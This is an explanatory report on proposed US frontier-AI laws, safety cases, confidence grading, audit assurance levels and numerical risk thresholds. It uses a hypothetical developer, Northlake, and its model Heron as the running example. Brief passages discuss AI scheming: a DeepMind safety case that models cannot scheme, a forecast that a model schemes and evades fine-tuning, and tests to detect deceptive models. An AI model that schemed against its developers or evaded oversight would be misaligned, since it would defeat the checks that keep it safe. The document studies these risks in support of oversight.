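The developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, blocking the verifier's access or misrepresenting facts in its response. But the bill lists no fine for receiving an adverse opinion, which also does not stop a release. The Commerce Department would write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, which might fill this gap. Fathom's main request was that the government get more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

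### Who must prove that a model should stop

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill of its own, the AEGIS Act, and has been showing it privately to members of Congress. Politico obtained a copy in October 2026. As Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes it, developers would have to establish safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and submit to periodic review by registered evaluators. The evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about any "imminent enumerated risk", and the FRONTIER Act gives verifiers the same deadline. The two proposals differ most over what happens next:

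| | FRONTIER Act | AEGIS draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can suspend a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Danger required | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or severe injuries |
| Causes that count | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes; loss of control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |

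In both, the government bears the burden of proof, but that burden is much lighter in the FRONTIER Act. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. The company could then demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show "adequate evidence" for the order to a hearing officer whom the Secretary appoints. A provisional order would last up to 45 days in most cases, and during that time courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on current facts. A court could set aside a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but not merely because the judge would have weighed the evidence differently.

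The FRONTIER Act may also require a less extreme danger than "imminent" implies. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a present or impending catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. Read literally, the definition covers a model that poses a material risk today, even if the disaster might be years away. A court could object that this reading makes the word "imminent" redundant, so the point would probably have to be litigated.

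Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would need to persuade a judge before it could stop the sale of a model. Press accounts do not specify how strong its evidence would have to be. For Heron, the department could show that testers had broken the safeguards twice and that the staff were unsure about the repairs, but it could not name a plot, an attacker or a date. A judge might find the risk foreseeable but not imminent, and Heron would stay on sale. A test of imminence is especially unsuitable for biological weapons, which can take years to develop. By the time an attack was close, the model might already have given the attackers all the help they needed.

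A serious argument for involving a judge is that officials could misuse a power to stop models against a company they dislike, and a judge who demands evidence is some protection against that. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models for everyone, according to Lawfare. The government never made the legal basis public, although Lawfare thought it was probably export control law. Access resumed on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

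Both proposals would restrict orders of this kind. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials, including the President, could halt a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's own procedure. An official who gave a different reason might still be able to use export controls. Anthropic's draft, as reported, is broader. It would bar every other department and officer from suspending a model's development, release or internal use.

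Anthropic defended the draft in a statement to Reuters, reported in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. It said the draft would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". It said the draft would also make developers test their models, disclose the results and get independent evaluations, as Anthropic had proposed in its "Advanced AI Framework" in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

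Nathan Calvin, now at the advocacy group Encode, was more critical and included the draft in his October list of Anthropic's failings. SB 1047's June 2024 draft put a developer in breach if it lacked good evidence of safety, whereas under Anthropic's draft a government could not halt a model without good evidence of imminent danger. As reported, Anthropic's draft also would not let a judge suspend a model merely because its developer lacked the "strong argument" for safety that Anthropic's own policy recommends.

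The proposals also raise a dispute over whether federal law should override state law. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", and its draft would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act would do much the same, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the Act's targets. It is less clear whether the Act would stop a state from banning models with an unreasonable risk, as New York's first text did, because a ban is neither a disclosure rule nor an audit. Another part of Obernolte's legislative package might block such a ban. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that it would override state laws on how companies build models, and that the override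 would last three years unless Congress renewed it.

### Testing before release, and the bills' prospects

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed that the government test AI models itself. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a programme in the Department of Energy for every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Officials would estimate the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control or an adversary using the model as a weapon. A developer that did not take part could not release its model and would face steep daily fines.

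This comes closest to an approval system, but developers appear to need only to participate before releasing a model. The account gives no maximum level of risk. Northlake might therefore cooperate fully, receive an alarming estimate for Heron and release it anyway. The estimate would come from someone with no commercial interest in the model, which SB 53 does not guarantee. The bill would also require the department to plan a permanent system of federal oversight, and Congress could add a risk limit then.

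Other proposals focus less on proof. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced in July, would require developers to maintain the ability to shut down their systems, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This would make a suspension order easier to carry out, regardless of who had to justify it. Senate Majority Leader John Thune has also drafted a bill on catastrophic AI risks with Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz.

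None of these had become law by the autumn of 2026. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported in September that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. The FRONTIER Act was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Anthropic's proposal was still an early, private draft on 5 November, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

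## Grading confidence in safety cases and audits

Illinois requires an annual audit of large AI developers, and OpenAI has called for something close to a safety case before frontier training continues. Researchers have proposed ways to grade how much confidence a reader should place in an audit report or a safety case.

Tests alone can't supply the confidence that a very dangerous system would need. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that if engineers know only that a system has run for some number of hours without failing, the chance that it will run that long again without failing is only about 50 percent. On that evidence alone, they would have to test for around 115,000 years to support a failure rate of one in a billion hours. Regulators still certify airliners because they know a great deal about an aircraft besides its test results. A safety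 case presents this other knowledge as an argument, which assessors must judge when they grade the case.

### Taking an argument apart

Barrett and colleagues tried this on a claim about cyberattacks. They applied Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building and checking safety cases, to a published template for an "inability" case, which argues that a model is too weak to cause the harm. The template's top claim is that deploying the model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. This rests on the narrower claims that the model would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. The template divides these further until it reaches claims that evidence supports directly, called leaf nodes because the argument looks like a tree when drawn as a diagram.

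Developers can't test a model for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on noticing such attacks after release. In Barrett and colleagues' hypothetical example, the developer claims that it needs at most seven days to detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline. This allows up to one day for monitoring to detect the attack, five for staff to revise the safety case, and one to take the model offline. The seven-day limit holds only if there is no delay between steps, and the developer has to state that condition as a separate "side-claim" so that reviewers can challenge it.

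A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. It may be a reason to think that a claim is false, that the evidence is poor, or that the evidence doesn't support the claim even if it is sound. One defeater here is that some new attacks have gone unnoticed for weeks. Another is that managers under commercial pressure might not follow a shutdown procedure that worked well in a drill. The developer must refute each defeater, change the system or the argument, or accept what is left as a residual doubt after assessing its risk. Until then, the affected claim is unsupported, and so is every claim that depends on it. The aim is to examine the case so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the decision.

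Developers are badly placed to find the defeaters in their own safety cases because they want the cases to succeed. Barrett and colleagues compare them to defence lawyers, whose bias does little harm as long as someone competent argues the other side. They recommend having people elsewhere in the company challenge the case, and then people outside it. They cite a missile defence system that outside reviewers found could launch by accident.

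Reviewers have since used *Assurance 2.0* on a real AI safety case. Google DeepMind had argued that its models could not scheme, or secretly work against their developers, because they lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of their own situation. According to the *Assurance 2.0* developers' web page, the company organized this work as a safety case but followed no specific method. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), each reviewer first read the case independently and noted concerns. The team then checked its logic, searched for counterclaims and weighed the evidence. A review like this can test an argument without quantifying overall confidence in it.

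### Adding the probabilities

To quantify confidence, assessors first estimate how likely each leaf claim is to be true, given its evidence. Some of these claims are easy to assess, such as a claim that a model scored below a certain level on a test. Others are forecasts, such as the claim that executives would shut down a profitable model within a day.

For forecasts, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. They had no time to consult human experts, so they used 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, and gave each a role such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. They ran up to five rounds, stopping early if the estimates were close enough. In the final figure, they gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed little.

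Barrett and colleagues tested this panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, about events after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities matched how often events happened more closely than those of the site's human forecasters did. The researchers then asked the panel about eight defeaters to the cyber case. It rated seven of them 62 to 73 percent likely to hold, and the eighth, that a model schemes and gets around fine-tuning, 19 percent likely. Repeating the procedure ten times changed the answers by only a few percentage points.

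That consistency makes the procedure easy for outsiders to repeat, but it isn't evidence that the answers are right, because all 50 "experts" have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots. The panel also gave less extreme probabilities than the human forecasters, which is a problem when a safe system may need leaf claims that are more than 99 percent certain.

The next step is to combine the estimates. Barrett and colleagues illustrated this with invented figures for the seven-day claim:

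| Claim | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the attack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Staff revise the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| The model goes offline within one day | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| Nobody delays between the steps | | 80% | 80% |

If all these claims are independent, the confidence in the conclusion is the product of the last column, about 17 percent. A more cautious method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100 percent. The seven doubts total 150 percent, so this method guarantees no confidence in the conclusion. To reach 95 percent by either method, each of the seven estimates would have to be about 99.3 percent, and these claims are only a small part of a full safety case.

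### When the premises depend on one another

Northlake, the invented company that wants to release its model Heron, might rest its safety case on five premises. Its tests cover the skills that an attacker would need. The testers drew out Heron's best performance. Northlake ran and scored the tests as it reports. The filters on the released product are as strong as the ones it tested. Staff will notice new ways around the filters in time. Suppose an assessor is 95 percent sure of each premise, and the conclusion needs all five. If they are independent,

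P(conclusion) = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

The assessor can be nearly certain of every step and still have almost a one in four chance of being wrong about the whole.

Dependence between the premises can move this figure in either direction. If a rushed schedule is the only thing that could make any premise false, and it would make all five false together, then they share a single 5 percent doubt and confidence in the conclusion is 95 percent. At the other extreme, if no two premises can be false at the same time, the doubts add up to 25 percent and confidence falls to 75 percent. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100 percent gives a valid minimum for confidence however the premises are related, although Barrett and colleagues describe the sum as assuming independence.

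The opposite happens when an argument has several lines of evidence and any one of them would be enough:

| How five premises at 95% support the conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|
| All must be true, and no two are ever false together | 75% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | 77% |
| All must be true, and they are false together or not at all | 95% |
| Any one is enough, and they are false together or not at all | 95% |
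| Any one is enough, and they are independent | Over 99.9999% |

Dependence between arguments therefore weakens a safety case most when the case relies on backup arguments, as Anthropic's does with its four lines of evidence against undiscovered misalignment.

A separate problem arises if the assessor makes the same error in judging every premise. If the assessor was too trusting and should have given each of Northlake's premises 90 percent, the figure that assumes independence should be 59 percent, not 77, and the calculation would not reveal the mistake.

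Bloomfield and Rushby have since stopped recommending multiplication and the sum of doubts for general use. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they object that both methods give very low figures for the top claim and largely ignore the shape of the argument. They still consider these calculations right for some steps, and discuss the seven-day claim in connection with them. For other steps, they choose the calculation according to why the claim has several parts. If the parts cover separate hazards, for example, the assessor averages the confidence in each part, giving more weight to the hazards that matter more.

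For overlapping evidence, they multiply the doubts instead. If testing makes an engineer 95 percent sure that a program contains no unreachable code, and a separate analysis of the code makes the engineer 90 percent sure, the doubts of 5 and 10 percent multiply to 0.5 percent, leaving 99.5 percent confidence. But the engineer also has to be sure that the testing and analysis are diverse and independent enough. If confidence in that is only 90 percent, the total falls to 89.5 percent. This is lower than the confidence from testing alone, even though a second piece of favourable evidence shouldn't reduce confidence. The new method therefore still needs an assessor who notices when its output makes no sense.

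### Why the numbers are hard to defend

Barrett and colleagues concluded that it may not yet be possible to produce a trustworthy absolute confidence figure for a whole safety case. The estimates for the lowest-level claims are often subjective, because no data exist or nobody knows whether old data will apply after release. A thorough case can also score worse than a careless one, because each added claim adds doubt. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors correct for this by hand, but the final number then depends on their adjustments.

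The safety case relies on monitoring to handle unknown kinds of attack, but there is some doubt about whether monitoring would detect them. Before accepting that doubt, the developer has to assess its risk, which requires some idea of what an unknown attack would do. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, so that the argument depends less on foreseeing the attack.

Safety engineers in other fields are sceptical of quantitative methods too. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* By Barrett and colleagues' account, 13 had negative views of these methods and one had a positive view. Some interviewees raised a problem of "confidence in confidence", meaning that an analyst who has calculated a confidence figure can still question whether to trust it.

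Bloomfield and Rushby use two disasters to show that both verbal and numerical estimates can mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood a "fair chance" of success differently, and the misunderstanding contributed to the failure. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were too low, although engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather. A regulator could likewise misunderstand Anthropic's "low" or rely on a precise figure from Northlake that is too optimistic.

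The numbers are more useful for comparing parts of an argument. In the seven-day example, Barrett and colleagues supposed that refuting the doubt about monitoring would raise confidence from 17 to 25 percent, while refuting the doubt about the shutdown would raise it only to 20 percent. A team with limited time would have reason to work on monitoring first, even if it did not believe the 17 percent figure was accurate. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) also reserved their calculations for cases that had already passed the logical checks, and mainly for less critical systems. The calculated figure therefore deserves least trust for a model that might cause a catastrophe, since such a model is about as critical as a system can be.

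Barrett and colleagues would show executives who make release decisions the quality of the evidence and argument, and the degree of scientific agreement, alongside any number. They think the most realistic goal may be a detailed shared understanding between developers and regulators. That goal is reasonable when both sides are candid, but it gives regulators no fixed threshold for refusal.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

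Accountants have graded confidence for much longer. ISAE 3000, their international standard for checking things other than past financial statements, has two levels, limited and reasonable assurance. Both depend on "assurance engagement risk", which KACR's *Glossary* (2009) defines as the risk that an auditor reaches an inappropriate conclusion about information that is materially wrong.

The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 Revised* (2022) requires the auditor to reduce that risk to an "acceptably low level in the circumstances" for reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, the remaining risk may be higher but must still be acceptable. Neither definition gives a percentage, so the auditor has to judge how much checking is enough.

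The level of assurance also determines how the auditor words the conclusion. With reasonable assurance, the auditor gives a positive opinion, such as "Northlake complied with its safety framework in all material respects." With limited assurance, the auditor writes that nothing has come to light to suggest that Northlake did not comply. ICPAK's *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025) describes the same division in a newer standard for sustainability reports, where limited assurance involves fewer procedures.

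The negative form of conclusion, "nothing has come to our attention", is easy to overrate. Suppose an auditor reads 3 of Northlake's 40 test records, interviews a manager and finds no problem. The conclusion would be true, but it would provide little evidence about the other 37 records. It would therefore be of little use to a regulator that wants developers to show safety affirmatively.

Even a positive opinion covers only the statement that the auditor checked. Under India's version of the standard for sustainability reports, which TaxGuru reproduces, the auditor aims to obtain assurance that the information is "free from material misstatement". If Northlake states that it followed its framework, the auditor can confirm this without deciding whether Heron is safe, even if the safety committee accepted a risk of 3 in 1,000.

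Some invented figures show how little the audit would then contribute. Say that the auditor is 95 percent sure that Northlake followed its framework, and that the risk is 3 in 1,000 if it did and 3 in 100 if it did not:

P(harm) = 0.95 × 0.003 + 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.00435

A perfect audit that confirmed compliance would lower this to 0.003, still 300 times the limit of 1 in 100,000 that Northlake claimed to meet. "Reasonable assurance" in the June 2024 draft of SB 1047 was more demanding because it concerned the risk from the model. An auditor could try to give that assurance, but would need an agreed way to measure the risk and would face all the difficulties that Barrett and colleagues found.

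### The AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research institute AVERI, proposes a scale for AI companies with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. Auditors should have more access to non-public information at higher levels. This access may include the inside of a model, its training process, the company's use of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff.

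| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the audit can support | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy reliance on information from the company | Mainly conclusions about a particular system | The best of existing practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A broader assessment of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
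| AAL-3 | Deeper access, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Conclusions about the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to detect serious deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

At AAL-1, an auditor might test Heron and read Northlake's account of how it trained the model. At AAL-2, the auditor might also see the safety committee's minutes and interview staff, who would admit they don't know whether the safeguards will hold for a year. An AAL-4 audit would have to work even if Northlake hid a second set of test results or gave the auditor a different model from the one it sells. Brundage and colleagues want companies and governments to fund research and early trials so that audits at the two highest levels become possible.

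A scale like this would help people interpret outside reviews. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August Risk Report agreed that a risk was low, but a reader who saw only the verdicts could not tell that one was based on much better access. The assessors OpenAI is bringing in-house may also go further than January's best practice, though their exact level would depend on what OpenAI lets them see.

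An AAL-4 audit could establish with great confidence that a company is reckless, so a high level doesn't mean that a model is safe. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look beyond a company's own policies and compare its systems and practices with regulations and industry best practice. This would expose a framework that demanded much less than competitors' frameworks do, but it would help less if the whole industry accepted too much risk.

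AI systems change constantly, so an audit conclusion that was accurate can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding list the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when one of them fails. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties to the company, and they want rules that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A non-profit body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, and the government would have final approval over its standards.

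Better audits would strengthen some parts of a safety case much more than others. If a thorough audit made Northlake's assessor 99.9 percent sure that the company had run and scored its tests as reported, confidence in the five-premise argument would rise from 77 to 81 percent. The auditor could also check that the filters on the released product are the ones Northlake tested. But complete and accurate records would not show whether the tests cover the skills an attacker needs, and the assessor would remain unsure about that until someone developed better tests.

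## Numerical risk thresholds set by regulators

An audit or a safety case can show that a risk is low enough only if someone has decided how low it must be. California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice leave most of that decision to the developer. *Affirmative safety* proposes that a regulator make it instead, by listing kinds of harm and setting a limit on the probability of each. Developers would have to show that their risks were below every limit.

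The paper gives eight limits as examples:

| Harm that AI causes or enables | Example limit |
|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 1 in 100,000 |
| Offensive cyber abilities | 1 in 100,000 |
| Widespread loss of control | 1 in 100,000 |
| Other major threats to national security | 1 in 100,000 |
| Misinformation that threatens national security or democratic institutions | 1 in 10,000 |
| Widespread increases in discrimination | 1 in 10,000 |
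| Economic shock from automation | 1 in 1,000 |
| Unprecedented concentration of power | 1 in 1,000 |

These limits are placeholders, but some still look odd. An unprecedented concentration of power could be as hard to reverse as a major cyberattack, yet its limit is 100 times looser. If the eight harms are independent and a developer exactly meets every limit, the chance that at least one of them happens is about 1 in 450, and the last two rows account for roughly nine-tenths of that chance.

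### What the number leaves open

The paper's biological example applies the limit to one developer's practices, but it gives no period. The table specifies neither a period nor whether a limit covers one model, one developer or the whole industry. Suppose that five developers each release four models a year, and that each of them uses up its full allowance for biological weapons. The chance of at least one disaster would then be:

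| What the 1 in 100,000 limit covers | In one year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each release | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Each developer, each year | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| The whole industry, each year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The first figure is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)²⁰, or about 0.0002. A limit for the whole industry protects the public best, but a regulator would have to divide it among the developers and reduce their shares whenever a new company entered the market.

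The harms are also loosely defined. The biological entry covers AI-enabled weapons that "lead to a major global security risk", and people could disagree even afterwards about whether that had happened. Northlake's hypothetical claim about its model Heron is much easier to assess because it concerns an attack that kills at least 1,000 people within twelve months.

The paper also does not specify how sure the regulator must be that a developer is under the limit. A developer could claim to comply whether it thinks it is slightly more likely than not to be under the limit or is 99.9 percent sure. The difference matters a great deal when the limit is 1 in 100,000, as Ord and colleagues' formula showed.

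*Affirmative safety* gives more detail about the evidence a developer could offer, which could come from a model's outputs, its internal workings and how the developer trained it. In one proposed test, the developer has to tell a deceptive model from an honest one by looking only at their internals, on inputs where both give identical answers. The paper also suggests evidence about the company, such as its information security, safety culture and emergency plans. All of this could make a regulator more confident, but it doesn't yield a probability, so a developer that passed every test would still need a way to derive a figure below 1 in 100,000 from the results.

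### Limits in other industries

Regulators elsewhere have used numerical limits for decades. Koessler and colleagues collected examples in their paper on risk thresholds, and *Affirmative safety* adds the American one for nuclear reactors:

| Field | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
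| US nuclear power | Damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year, acceptable below 1 in a million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable above 1 in a billion per year, acceptable below 1 in 100 billion |

Each of these limits applies to a unit of exposure, such as a flight-hour or a year of operation, unlike the limits in *Affirmative safety*. Many industries also use both an upper and a lower limit. When a risk falls between them, a company may proceed only if it has reduced the risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth. In Britain, this is called the "reasonably practicable" principle.

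By the British transport standard, Northlake's claimed risk of 1 in 100,000 is in the middle band, so the company would have to keep making improvements that were worth their cost. By the Swiss standard it is 10,000 times too high. A regulator that wanted to copy another industry would therefore still have to choose which one. (A limit that researchers have proposed for losing control of AI is lower than Northlake's figure, at 1 in 100 million per year.)

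Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Koessler and colleagues found few systematic attempts to weigh costs against benefits. In one such attempt, the maritime industry calculated how much benefit aviation provides for each death it risks and applied the same ratio to ships. It estimated aviation's benefits from company revenues. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits because it may leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery.

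When each category of risk has its own limit, the total permitted risk depends on the number of categories. Rocket launches in the United States once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. A single limit of 100 in a million for all three together later replaced them, which left the total about the same. If an AI regulator divided one category into three and gave each the original limit, it would triple the risk permitted in that category.

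### Why the number should inform the decision

*Affirmative safety* would bar a developer from proceeding unless it can show that its risk is below the limit. Koessler and colleagues also want numerical limits and think regulators have the most legitimacy to set them, but they would not yet let a risk estimate alone decide whether a model is released.

Proponents of a risk limit argue mainly that it concerns the harm itself, whereas computing power and capability are only proxies. Measuring different dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths, would also help a regulator be equally strict about all of them. Capability thresholds that a company picks one at a time might accidentally allow much more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. If the regulator sets the limit in advance, a company can't look at its risk estimate first and then decide that this much risk is acceptable.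 The company can still choose its own safeguards, so the rule doesn't go out of date when someone invents better ones.

A strong argument against numerical thresholds is that the risk is hard to estimate, partly because no one holds all the relevant information. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about who might attack and where society is vulnerable. A regulator could combine the two, which is another reason to give it a role.

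A second objection is that AI, like electricity, has so many uses that its makers cannot foresee all the consequences or take responsibility for them. Koessler and colleagues reply that the law already deals with this problem by deciding which consequences count. They would concentrate on single events that cause great harm and for which no company further down the chain could be held responsible.

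A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to have separate assessors estimate how much a model helps with each step of a biological attack: coming up with the idea for the weapon, acquiring the materials, producing more of the agent, preparing it and releasing it. An assessor who sees only one step would find it harder to steer the overall estimate. Setting any limit also requires painful judgments about the value of a life or the interests of future generations. Declining to set one would leave those judgments to companies, which already make them implicitly whenever they release a model.

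Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest milder consequences for exceeding a limit. The company might have to tell its board or the regulator, who could have the power to refuse, or it might have to run deeper tests with outsiders. Koessler and colleagues mainly recommend using a limit to help set capability thresholds, which requires a model that connects capability to harm.

### From a test score to an estimate of harm

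SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has tried to build such models for cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They started with cyberattacks because criminals already use AI and there are some records. The method in the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), is meant to also cover biological weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

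Each scenario has four factors:

expected damage per year = A × n × p × D

Here A is the number of attackers, n is the number of attempts each makes in a year, p is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from a successful attempt. The researchers estimate p by dividing an attack into steps, such as getting into a network, moving through it and stealing data. They do this using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so p is the product of the steps' probabilities of success, each calculated assuming the earlier steps succeeded.

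Murray and colleagues first estimate the four factors for attackers without useful AI. They then ask experts how each factor would change if the attackers had a model able to solve a particular benchmark task. The tasks come from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws. The study uses five tasks of increasing difficulty from each. For every factor and task, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two.

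A computer then combines the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. It repeatedly picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. The resulting spread of possible damage figures reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreements among experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses expert judgment of this kind to estimate the risks of power plants.

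### One scenario: ransomware

In the scenario human experts assessed, a gang of about ten people attacks a company with roughly 75 to 250 employees. The gang gets in through a flaw in internet-facing software, copies the company's data, encrypts the originals, and demands money both to unlock them and to keep the copies private.

No one publishes a count of such gangs, so Murray and colleagues estimated it. They assumed that eight large ransomware providers had 700 criminal partners in total, and that about 200 of those were gangs of the right kind. They then assumed that 40 percent of these gangs were interested in companies of this size, which left 80. Of those, they assumed 40 percent would use both forms of extortion, which left 32, and that 29 percent of the 32 would get in through a software flaw. Their estimate was about 10 gangs, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

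Past cases suggested about 350 attempts a year for each gang. A calculation from staff time gave six a week, but the researchers halved it because they doubted that ten people could manage so many, which left about 150 a year. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500. They also found a report of 493 million ransomware attempts worldwide in 2022, which would mean about 160,000 for each criminal they thought was involved. They suspected that such figures count each phishing email or scan as an attack.

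The best guesses give 2,000 attempts a year. The total would be 75 if both factors were at the bottom of their ranges and 20,000 if both were at the top. The two factors are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but the uncertainty is already large before considering success rates, damage or AI.

If we assume, for illustration, that the other two factors are a 1 percent success rate and $500,000 of damage per success, the expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by half, the expected damage rises to about $51 million a year, because 1.5⁴ is about 5.06. Modest help at every stage can therefore increase the damage more than a large improvement at one stage, and a test of a single ability could miss this combined effect.

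The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give 50 sets of estimates, discuss them with the others and then revise them. Their estimates differed much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, and the quantity estimates differed most for the hardest benchmark tasks. One expert apparently overlooked the figure without AI and gave a value three times lower. Another gave the same answer for every task linked to one factor.

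Because this takes so much expert time, Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other eight scenarios. They had it answer as five imaginary specialists, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. They also had it assess the ransomware scenario, to compare its estimates with the human panel's. Its probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70 percent lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was much higher, in some cases more than ten times the model's.

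The AI of October 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in two (state espionage and ransomware against large companies). The two reductions are doubtful. The imaginary specialists thought current AI tools might hinder attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those for attackers without AI. Removing a long tail of very high values lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same.

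Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They assume that attackers have full access to the AI, with no working safeguards, and that defenders don't improve. Both assumptions tend to overstate the risk, while leaving out entirely new kinds of attack tends to understate it. They also assessed current AI eleven months before OpenAI released Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks. To allow for later models, they estimated the risk from an AI that can solve the hardest tasks in both benchmarks, but this meant asking experts to judge abilities that nobody had yet seen.

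### Turning the estimate into a rule

*Affirmative safety* would not limit expected damage. The $10 million in the invented example could describe 20 attacks a year that cost $500,000 each, or a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion. A regulator worried about catastrophes would need to distinguish these cases, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a certain amount. They also warn that experts find it hard to judge extreme outcomes by intuition.

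The regulator would then have to decide which figure from the spread of estimates must be below the limit. In the human panel's results for ransomware, a few very high values pulled the average above the middle half of the estimates. Suppose eight of nine experts put Heron's risk at 1 in a million and the ninth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in a million, a tenth of the permitted 1 in 100,000, but the average is about 1.1 in 10,000, eleven times the limit. SaferAI's simulation gives every expert equal weight, so its average would be the higher figure.

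The average is the better guide if the ninth expert might be right, because it takes into account the small chance that the risk is large. But then the outcome depends on one person, and Northlake could pass by choosing a different panel. A regulator could prevent this by appointing the experts itself and publishing their reasons. It could also see exactly where the ninth expert disagreed with the others, which Murray and colleagues consider one of the main benefits of using numbers.

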